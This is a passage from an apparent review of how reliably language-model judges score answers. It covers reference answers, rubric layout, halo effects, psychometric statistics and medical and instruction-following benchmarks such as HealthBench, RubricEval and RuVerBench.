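Li and colleagues tested the effect of reference answers on general-purpose judges that had no further training. Adding a reference answer labelled 5 changed 35% to 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and benchmark. For GPT-4o, it changed 46% of the scores on both BiGGen Bench and FLASK. The changed scores on FLASK moved by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 under the descending rubric order.

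These larger changes seem to have been improvements, so the high flip rate here was a sign that the judge had received useful information. With the reference, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose from 0.615 to 0.634 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.592 to 0.656 on FLASK. The higher figures come from a majority vote over three runs, which may account for part of the gain. But in Li and colleagues' single-run results, a reference labelled 5 was also among the best options on both benchmarks.

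When the reference was instead labeled from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 judges tended to give the answer a score close to that label. It isn't clear how much of this effect came from the label itself, because Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write a new reference for each lower score, which changed the text along with the number. Showing the same text once labeled 2 and once labeled 4 would isolate the effect of the label.

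### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

Prometheus includes a reference answer so that the judge doesn't have to work one out itself, which assumes that the judge relies on the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this assumption by taking factual questions from four datasets and replacing each correct reference with a wrong one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either a plausible alternative (Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper) or a random name unrelated to football.

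They then wrote one candidate answer to match each reference. The judge had to mark a candidate as correct if it agreed with the reference in the prompt and incorrect if it didn't. A judge that followed this instruction would be equally accurate with true and false references. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of school science questions, for five of the 13 judges.

| Judge | True reference | Random false reference | True reference (plausible set) | Plausible false reference |
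|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell to chance on a task that only required comparing two short texts. In most of the errors, the judge rejected a candidate that matched the false reference. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, so Llama, at 36.2%, must also have accepted some true answers that contradicted the reference.

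The judges seem to have relied on their own knowledge rather than the reference. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer to the question, accuracy hardly fell. Accuracy also fell more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to know with confidence.

Changing the instructions helped only partly. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ with random references from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because the reasoning gave it more chance to recall the true answer. With plausible references, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

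Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 don't support their claim that the failure is a fundamental limitation that greater model capacity doesn't remove. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost far less than the non-reasoning version. Newer models with built-in reasoning were reliably better, but larger models of the same generation were not.

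Overriding a false reference can also be right, since most people would want a grader to notice a mistake in a teacher's answer key. The experiment therefore measures how closely judges follow the reference. Following it is useful when the reference is more up to date than the model or when a company has its own rules. The experiment covers only factual questions, so we can't assume that judges treat a letter or essay used as a reference the same way.

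### When the reference leaves out correct answers

Judges can also rely too much on the reference answer. A question may have correct answers that the reference leaves out, and a good essay may look nothing like the reference essay.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied 998 answers from an existing dataset of factual questions, each of which has a list of accepted answers. Human annotators looked up the facts for 400 of these answers without seeing the lists. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks as incorrect are factually correct.

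DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then scored the answers from 0 to 1 using three different prompts that included only the list of accepted answers. It marked down correct answers much more than it gave credit to wrong ones. Correct answers scored an average of 0.161 to 0.198 below 1, depending on the prompt, while wrong answers averaged only 0.027 to 0.071.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem with a grader that accepts an answer if it matches the list and otherwise consults a short note based on Wikipedia. The program searches for the note using only the question, so the answer can't influence which note it finds. This grader's shortfall on correct answers was 0.082, about half that of the others. But it was more lenient with wrong answers, giving them an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 for the best of the three simpler prompts.

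Lee and colleagues count it as an error when a judge departs from the reference, while Feng and colleagues count it as an error when a judge sticks too closely to an incomplete one. Their advice is compatible if a match counts for more than a mismatch. A match with a reliable reference is strong evidence that an answer is correct, but a mismatch may only mean that the reference is incomplete. In Feng and colleagues' earlier data, a judge that used only the list wrongly accepted 5 answers out of 624 but wrongly rejected 66.

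A mismatch with the reference should be even weaker evidence against a response in rubric-based benchmarks, where the reference is just one example of an answer that deserves a 5. GPT-4 may have treated the contents of the reference as requirements when it marked down a response on reasons to choose a local shop because the response left out the advantages of chain stores. The BiGGen Bench prompt includes a warning not to penalise a valid alternative merely because its wording differs, but the standard Prometheus prompt does not.

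### Comparing judges under more than one layout

Small changes in correlation can still reorder a ranking of judges. The table shows the Pearson correlations that Li and colleagues reported between the judges' scores and GPT-4.1's gold scores on Vicuna Bench, for three orders of the score descriptions.

| Judge | Ascending | Descending | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.750 |
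| Qwen3-8B | 0.728 | 0.665 | 0.605 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.719 | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.612 | 0.666 | 0.619 |

GPT-4o ranks first under every layout on all four benchmarks. On this benchmark, Qwen3-8B ranks second with the usual order and last with the other two. Someone who tested only the usual order would conclude that it judges better than a model of the same family with four times as many parameters. A drop of 0.12 is probably too large to be chance with 320 answers, but the study has no reruns to confirm this.

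A clear lead like GPT-4o's can therefore persist when the layout changes, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on a single prompt is weak evidence that one judge is better. Testing each judge with three or more random orders, and repeating one of those orders, would show how much of a difference in scores comes from the prompt and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

Comparing rubric layouts would not show which one gives the best judgments, particularly on Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, where GPT-4.1 produced the gold scores. GPT-4.1 probably read the score descriptions in ascending order. If that order affected its scores, a judge that used the same order could match them more closely without being any closer to the scores a careful person would give. Checking this would require scores from people who had read the same rubrics.

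## Whether scores follow the criterion the judge was given

A judge that should be scoring one criterion, such as politeness, could instead report its general impression of the answer. Psychologists call this a halo effect and have documented it in human raters since 1920. Agreement with gold scores may not reveal it, because an answer that is good in one respect is often good in others. Researchers have looked for it by comparing a judge's scores for the same answer on several criteria, and by editing answers so that only one quality changes.

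### How well the criteria predict the overall verdict

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. The judge compares each response model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. They had each of four judges compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict, in a single output. Each verdict was one of five options, from "much better" to "much worse", converted to a score from 1 to 5.

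If the judge builds its overall verdict from the five criteria, the criterion scores should predict it. Feuer and colleagues call the share of the variance they predict schematic adherence, and estimate it with a regression:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall score in comparison *i*, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion *j*, and $\beta_j$ is the regression's weight for that criterion. $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the overall score that the criteria don't predict, $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted overall score, and $\bar{o}$ is the average overall score. A second regression adds squares and products of the criterion scores, so that correctness, for example, could count for more in a complete answer. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two $R^2$ values.

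| Judge | Simple regression | With squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

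Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics. But their prompt also told the judge to decide how much each criterion should matter for each task, and a regression with one set of weights can't capture this. Suppose correctness alone decides half of the comparisons and style alone decides the other half, and the two scores are unrelated and vary equally. The best regression gives each criterion a weight of 0.5 and explains only half of the variance, even though the judge follows its criteria perfectly. If five such criteria each decided a fifth of the comparisons, 80% of the variance would remain unexplained. The paper defines a version with separate weights for clusters of similar questions, which would address this problem, but the shares in the table come from regressions with one set of weights.

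Unreadable output also adds noise. When the program that extracted the verdicts failed to find one, it recorded a tie. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's criterion verdicts without reasoning, but for fewer than 0.1% of GPT-4o mini's. These failures probably explain only a small part of the difference between the two judges, because about 60% of QwQ's variance was unexplained with both sets of response models, even though its failure rate without reasoning was 5.2% with one set and 0.8% with the other.

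High schematic adherence doesn't prove careful judging either. A judge that chose a winner first and then copied its choice into all five criteria would have an $R^2$ of 1. The measure tests whether the overall verdict fits the criterion scores, which may themselves be wrong.

### Correlations between the criteria

Feuer and colleagues also report that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. They take this as evidence that the judges could not tell the criteria apart.

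If correctness and style had a correlation of 0.93 across individual comparisons, it would hardly matter which one the judge favoured. In the example with two criteria, the regression would then explain 96.5% of the variance. So either changes in the weights explain little of the unexplained variance, or the correlation of 0.93 doesn't describe individual comparisons.

The paper doesn't specify what the correlations compare, but they may well compare rankings of the response models. If so, high correlations would be unsurprising, because the response models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Any competent judge would rank GPT-4 higher for correctness, completeness and style.

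Their more formal check of discriminant validity uses the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which compares correlations between different criteria with correlations within one criterion:

$$\text{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{|r|_{ij}}{\sqrt{|r|_{ii}\,|r|_{jj}}}$$

The numerator is the average size of the correlations between scores for criterion *i* and scores for criterion *j* across questions. The denominator combines the average correlations within each criterion. For example, if scores on different questions have an average correlation of 0.40 within correctness, 0.40 within style, and 0.36 between the two, the ratio is 0.90. The conventional limit is 0.85, so the two criteria would count as too similar. Feuer and colleagues combine the ratio with a factor analysis, which estimates a few hidden qualities behind the scores and tests whether each criterion depends mainly on its own.

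Correctness, completeness and style were only moderately distinct by these measures. Conciseness was more distinct but had little influence on the overall verdict. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety scores did badly, largely because it gave no readable safety verdict in 33% of comparisons.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the judgments into Elo-style ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the simple regression and 100% in the larger one. They argue that the ratings hide the judges' incoherence. However, the larger regression has 21 coefficients, and each set of response models had at most 12 members, so the regression would fit any ratings perfectly if each data point was one model's rating. Averaging over hundreds of questions also removes much of the noise in single verdicts, so a judge can be erratic on individual answers and still rank models in line with its criteria.

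### Telling a halo from real quality

None of these statistics uses human scores, so they can't show how strongly the criteria ought to correlate. Scores for correctness and completeness may rise and fall together because correct answers are usually more complete, or because the judge's overall impression of an answer affects both scores (a halo effect). Human raters can show the same effect, so a judge's correlations mean little without human ones for comparison.

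In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the two explanations using student essays with human scores. A standard model from educational testing predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. The halo is how strongly the differences between actual and predicted scores correlate across criteria. If the model predicts a 3 on every criterion but the judge gives a 4 on all of them, the extra point counts as halo.

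Sunkavalli preregistered a comparison of 12 judges on Portuguese essays with trained human raters on English essays, and the judges' average halo was higher (0.26 against 0.15). When Sunkavalli then had judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the judges showed less halo than the humans.

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
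| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge had a stronger halo than the more halo-prone human rater. Sunkavalli rightly still considers the question open. The human raters' halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model was fitted to people alone, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when it was fitted to people and judges together. Halo figures therefore cannot be compared between studies that fit the model differently.

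Some researchers recommend scoring each criterion separately to avoid halos, and the main experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) do so. When six of Sunkavalli's cheaper judges scored each criterion in its own prompt, the halo shrank for five of them, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem with joint scoring, in which the verdict on one criterion for the same answer depends on which other criteria are in the prompt. When Feuer and colleagues tried separate scoring, the raw scores changed a lot but the ranking of response models mostly did not, so they concluded that joint scoring hadn't caused the failures they found. A stable ranking doesn't support this conclusion, because halos can shrink without changing the ranking.

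Results on SummEval, the benchmark of machine-written summaries, are mixed. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's scores for different criteria correlated with each other much more strongly than human scores did. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, as they scored summaries on four criteria, one per prompt. In both models, each criterion had its own set of internal features that distinguished good summaries from bad ones, which suggests that the models didn't apply one general notion of quality to all four. Crowd workers, by contrast, had barely distinguished between the criteria in their ratings.

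A judge that tells the criteria apart can still give wrong scores. Both of these judges agreed with the experts on fluency less than chance would predict, with Krippendorff's alphas of −0.42 and −0.11. The rubric may have contributed, because it required text without formatting problems and all the SummEval summaries are in lower case. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the models' internal activity just before they gave a score, and its alphas with the experts were much higher, at 0.56 and 0.60. So the internal activity contained usable information about fluency that the models' scores didn't reflect. Part of the gain may have come from calibration, though, because the predictor was trained on expert ratings and could learn how generously the experts scored.

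### Why internal consistency is weak evidence

Feuer and colleagues combine their measures into an index of "psychometric validity". Half of it depends on Cronbach's alpha, which extends the KR-20 coefficient to items that can take more than two scores. They treat each question as a test item, so alpha measures how consistently the scores on different questions rank the response models. Alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style.

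With so many questions, a high alpha is easy to reach. If the average correlation between questions is $\bar{\rho}$ and there are *K* questions, the standardised form is

$$\alpha = \frac{K\bar{\rho}}{1 + (K-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

For 500 questions, an average correlation of only 0.02 gives an alpha of 0.91.

Consistent mistakes can also raise reliability. Zhu found nearly identical KR-20 values for a judge's verdicts on science answers (0.522) and for error-free verdicts (0.523). A further check on the same answers showed that random errors at the judge's actual error rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470. The judge's errors did not lower it this much because they clustered within answers and questions. A halo is one such cluster, since the judge is too generous or too harsh on many criteria at once. Similarly, a judge that always favoured one response model's style would rank the models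 very consistently from question to question.

Zhu also warns against two statistics that look like measures of accuracy at a pass mark. The dependability index compares how far answers' scores are from the pass mark with the noise in those scores. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass-or-fail decision would match one made with a much larger pool of similar criteria. The table shows both for a pass mark of five points out of ten.

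| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail decisions that match gold | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

The dependability index and Livingston-Lewis accuracy are both lower for a perfect scorer than for the judge. They depend on the answers and the checklist as much as on the judge, so their values alone are not grounds for rejecting or trusting a judge. Zhu advises also computing every such coefficient on the gold verdicts, and reporting how often the judge accepts missing points and rejects present ones. These error rates are much more useful for predicting how the judge will behave. Here it accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected 0.1% of present ones.

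### Changing one quality at a time

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what changes. Chen and colleagues edited scientific sentences and asked judges whether each sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. Some edits changed how much the sentence claimed, and others changed only its form. The two measures are

$$S = P\left[J(x) = J(Tx)\right] \text{ for edits that preserve the quality}$$

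$$R = P\left[J(x) \neq J(Tx)\right] \text{ for edits that change it}$$

where *x* is the original sentence, *Tx* the edited one and *J* the judge's verdict. *S* measures stability and *R* responsiveness. A good judge needs both to be high. One that gave every sentence the same verdict would have an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, and one that changed its verdict after every edit would have the reverse.

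One of the paper's examples changes "results suggest M may reduce noise" to "M reduces noise". The edit keeps the topic and the direction of the effect and adds no words, but it presents a possibility as a fact. If the evidence is a single small trial in which noise fell slightly, the original is acceptable but the edited sentence overclaims, so a judge of overclaiming should change its verdict. Reordering the original to "M may reduce noise, the results suggest" should not change the verdict.

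A language model wrote the edits, a model from a different family checked them, and the judges came from other families again. Because a model might miss the same changes as the judges, three annotators decided which sentence in each pair claimed more. They saw the evidence but not which sentence was the original. A majority agreed with the intended direction for 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim. Only 96 of the 190 edits meant to preserve the claim passed this check, mainly because the annotators disagreed about edits that lengthened a sentence. One annotator, for example, thought that explaining a term changed the claim.

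Chen and colleagues tested seven judges across four domains. The judges graded each sentence, and the researchers set a cutoff for each judge to turn grades into verdicts while keeping *S* at 0.90 or above. *S* averaged 0.945 and *R* averaged 0.319, so the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the edits that should not have changed them and 31.9% of those that should have. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56% of the changes in the claim, and Llama 4 Scout did so after 9%.

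| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removal of the conditions of the observation | Yes | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
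| Removal of a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reordered clauses | No | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | No | 5.3% |
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |

All seven judges responded more to edits that widened a claim than to edits that made it more certain. Responsiveness averaged 0.383 for the first kind of edit and 0.262 for the second. The paper's abstract also states that asking a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but the main text lists this experiment as not yet done.

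The gap between 0.945 and 0.319 is large, but judges may have detected more than 31.9% of the changes. If the cut lies between 2 and 3, a judge that lowers its grade from 5 to 4 has detected the change without altering its verdict. *R* could also overstate detection, because as defined it counts any change of verdict, including one in favour of the overclaiming sentence. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, and a stronger one might do better.

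Chen and colleagues used the same criterion throughout. A judge that accepted "M reduces noise" may have failed to detect the lost hedge, or detected it but gave more weight to the sentence being clear and direct. Only in the second case would it have failed to follow the criterion. Distinguishing the two cases requires having the judge assess the same sentences under another criterion, such as clarity. The reversed criteria that Bagaria and colleagues tested don't distinguish them, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite.

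### Scoring the same answer under several rubrics

The adapted Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench have only one rubric per prompt, so their gold scores can't show how strongly criteria correlate or how a score should change under another rubric. Sunkavalli's essay data suggest how well a judge could do while ignoring the rubric. Human raters' scores for different traits had average correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 in that sample. If a judge reproduced a person's scores for one trait exactly and reported them as scores for another, they would correlate with the person's scores for the second trait at about that level. For comparison, GPT-4o's correlation with the gold scores on the adapted Vicuna Bench was 0.770.

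A crossed design removes this ambiguity by giving each answer a gold score under at least two rubrics. For example, a judge scoring two notes to a neighbour with a noisy dog, one curt and one courteous but rambling, might ignore the criterion and score general quality.

| Note | Criterion | Gold score | Judge that ignores the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | Politeness | 2 | 3 |
| Courteous but rambling | Politeness | 5 | 4 |
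| Curt | Brevity | 5 | 3 |
| Courteous but rambling | Brevity | 2 | 4 |

The judge's scores correlate perfectly with the gold scores on politeness alone, but the correlation over all four rows is zero. A more direct statistic takes the politeness score minus the brevity score for each answer and compares the judge's differences with the gold differences. Here the gold differences are −3 and 3, and the judge's are both 0. Subtraction removes any general impression that raised or lowered both scores equally.

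The design reveals little unless the rubrics sometimes favour different answers. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such conflicts, for judges that can read images. It has 425 prompts, each with two answers and human verdicts on several criteria, such as creativity and factual accuracy. Three annotators judged one criterion at a time, and the team kept a verdict only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. For 315 of the prompts, the human verdicts favoured different answers on different criteria.

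Xiong and colleagues use three measures. Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge gets every criterion right. Trade-off sensitivity is the share of prompts with conflicting criteria on which the judge prefers different answers under at least one conflicting pair. The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting pairs on which the judge gets both criteria right.

The highest pluralistic accuracy among 25 judges was 32.8% on open-ended prompts and 53.2% on reasoning problems. People's verdicts conflicted on 206 of the 299 open-ended prompts, so a judge that preferred the same answer under every criterion could still be completely right on the other 93, or 31.1%, which is only slightly below the best judge's score. On the reasoning problems, such a judge could reach at most 13.5%, so the best judge there must have responded to the criteria. The other two measures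 are more useful for detecting a halo, because such a judge would score zero on both.

These results probably understate how well judges do on ordinary answers. The team discarded pairs where GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed on the better answer overall, then favoured pairs with conflicting criteria. The judges are also more than a year old.

The same design would work for the adapted chat benchmarks. Adding a second rubric to each MT-Bench prompt would require 320 new gold scores for the existing answers. These should come from people, because a model prone to the halo effect would score the answers too similarly under both rubrics, making a judge with the same bias appear correct. FLASK already has human scores for each answer on several skills, so researchers could compute the differences without collecting new data.

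A crossed test also needs a control for wording, since a judge might change its score because the second rubric uses different words. Zhu proposes scoring the same answers with several paraphrases of the instructions, and each rubric could be paraphrased the same way. Scores should then stay the same when a rubric is paraphrased, and change with the criterion when the gold scores do. These checks apply Chen and colleagues' two measures to the rubric instead of the answer. Three paraphrases would not be enough to estimate reliability precisely. In Zhu's simulations of a judge whose scores depended only on the answer and the phrasing, the average reliability was 0.865, but single studies with three phrasings mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

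## Tests that check one criterion at a time

A judge that scores from 1 to 5 has to make several decisions. When scoring a curt note to a neighbour, for example, it must notice the accusing tone, decide how much that matters and choose the score description that fits best. If it gives a 3 where the gold score is 2, we can't tell which decision was wrong. A checklist rubric separates the decisions, so testers can compare each yes-or-no verdict with its own label.

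Checking one criterion at a time still leaves some hard choices. If the criterion is that the note says what should change, the judge has to decide whether "Sort it out" counts. Someone also has to choose the criteria, weight them and combine the verdicts into a score.

### HealthBench and its physicians

Many later medical benchmarks are modeled on HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Each item is a conversation that ends with a user's message. For each conversation, physicians wrote roughly a dozen criteria describing what a good answer contains and which errors it avoids, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria the judge marks as met, divided by the highest possible total.

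HealthBench also has 34 "consensus criteria", such as one about emergency referrals, that apply to many conversations. Its grader, GPT-4.1, was compared with physicians on these criteria only. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, usually two verdicts per pair. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

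GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of 0.44. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for physicians compared with one another in the same way, and 0.698 for Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model. By this measure, both models agree with physicians about as much as physicians agree with one another.

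Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's score mainly reflects the physicians' disagreement, which limits how well any judge can do. The limit is real, but it is well above 0.709. If every combination had exactly two verdicts, both physicians would have said "met" for about 66% and "not met" for about 12%. A judge that sided with the physicians whenever they agreed would have a macro F1 between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it marked the rest. GPT-4.1 must therefore have contradicted agreeing physicians fairly often. (The same assumptions predict 0.68 for one physician against another, close to the reported 0.672.)

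Some of the disagreement seems avoidable. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of combinations when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied. They disagreed on 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as when nothing was uncertain. Agreement can be much higher on other medical criteria. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), individual physicians had an average macro F1 of 0.904 against a reference set by two colleagues, with a fourth physician breaking ties.

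A larger gap in the evidence is that a grader tested on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which are shared across conversations, may behave differently on the others. Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation. These made up 85% of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's AI Overviews. When *MeditronFO* replaced GPT-4.1 with its own grader, the scores of the model being graded fell by 6.4 points on the consensus criteria but apparently rose on the full benchmark.

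### Current judges on medical criteria

Newer judges don't do clearly better against HealthBench's original labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared the majority verdict of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with the physicians' majority and found a macro F1 of about 0.68. The comparison excluded ties between physicians, which should have made the labels easier to match. The judges ran with little or no reasoning, which may have lowered the score.

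Results are better where disagreements between physicians were resolved. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese health care. Two physicians independently judged one model's answers against the criteria, and the research team, led by its physicians, resolved the differences. The table compares judges with the 997 resulting labels. The last column is the average error in an answer's total score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

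| Judge | F1, balanced over both verdicts | Error in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | 0.144 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 | 0.197 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | 0.226 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.795 | 0.261 |
| One physician against the other | 0.756 | 0.235 |

Every judge scored higher than the physicians, but the comparison favors the judges because it measures their agreement with settled labels and the physicians' agreement with each other. If each physician were wrong 14% of the time, independently of the other, the two would agree on about 76% of verdicts, as they did here. Each would still match the correct labels 86% of the time, about as often as the best judges did.

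An average error of 0.14 or more is also large for a single answer, given that the 18 response models in the study had average scores between 0.29 and 0.63. Much of this error would cancel out when scores are averaged over many answers.

Adapting the criteria also exposed faults in the originals. One HealthBench criterion deducted 8 points for giving desirable first-aid instructions. In another case, one physician's criterion awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication, and another physician's deducted 10 for the same advice. A judge could correctly decide whether a response meets each of these criteria and still produce a meaningless total score.

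### RubricEval and labels from models

HealthBench relied on a large team of physicians for its labels. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead used models to label 3,486 judgments about whether an answer follows instructions. Its 4,273 instructions and 20,685 criteria came from existing benchmarks and were all written or checked by people. Open models answered the instructions normally, so their failures were natural.

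Four base judges (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1) marked each answer's whole checklist at once, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The base judges then marked the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label, which produced an easy set of 2,034 judgments. If they still disagreed, two meta-judges, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their reasoning. Verdicts on which both meta-judges agreed became the labels in a hard set of 1,452 judgments, and Pan and colleagues discarded the rest.

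GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 84.4% on the easy set to 56.0% on the hard set, where guessing would give 50%. On the hard set, GPT-5.1 reached 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

None of these figures estimates how often a judge errs in ordinary use, because even the easy set contains only criteria that the base judges initially disagreed about. The easy and hard sets together make up 17% of the original criteria. The base judges' low scores on the hard set also result partly from how its items were selected. On every hard item, at least one of the four base judges had contradicted the label, so if they repeated their verdicts, their average accuracy could not exceed 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55.7% is therefore not comparable with the score of a judge that had no part in choosing the items.

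Some of the labels are also wrong. Two annotators checked 160 judgments, and their agreed verdicts matched 85.0% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.70. A judge that always agreed with these annotators would score only about 85%, so the hard set may be unable to show that any judge is better than o3.

The hard labels may be less accurate than that average. In an earlier check of 506 judgments, unanimous base judges were right 96.6% of the time and agreeing meta-judges 85.4%. These rates imply about 92% accuracy for the whole benchmark, well above the 85.0% that the annotators found. The earlier check may have been too easy, because half of its answers were GPT-4.1 edits made to satisfy or break a criterion. But if the easy labels were 96.6% correct, and the 160 judgments had the same mix of easy and hard labels as the benchmark, only about 69% of the hard labels would be correct.

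The top scorer, o3, also helped set the labels. Every hard label is a verdict that o3 reached after reading the base judges' reasoning, and in the test o3 had to give its verdict without that reasoning. That role didn't guarantee a high score, since a version of DeepSeek-R1, the other meta-judge, scored only 73.6%. But it could easily account for o3's 1.8-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

Pan and colleagues also report that judges do better when they mark one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% this way and 70.4% when it marked the whole checklist at once. However, the labels in the easy set came from GPT-4.1 and the other base judges marking one criterion at a time, so GPT-4.1's 95.7% on that set is mostly agreement with itself. On the hard set, GPT-4.1 gained only 4 points from marking criteria separately. Qwen2.5 32B, which wasn't a base judge, gained 11 points on the easy set and 5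 on the hard set.

### RuVerBench and labels from people

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* avoids these problems with RuVerBench, whose 2,458 labels all come from people. Of these, 1,615 are for reports by "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write long answers. The other 843 are for logs of coding agents, which edit software over many steps. The reports average 7,100 tokens, and the logs average 49,400.

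Two groups labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the labels (kappa 0.81) and resolved the others by going back to the evidence. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the 18 judges.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
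| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges score almost as high as the human annotators, whose verdicts helped determine the labels. Small models now do nearly as well as large ones on research reports, but not on coding logs, where the evidence may be spread over dozens of steps. Differences of 2 or 3 points on the logs could be due to chance, because only 145 of the 843 criteria were not met, and those 145 determine half of the balanced accuracy score.

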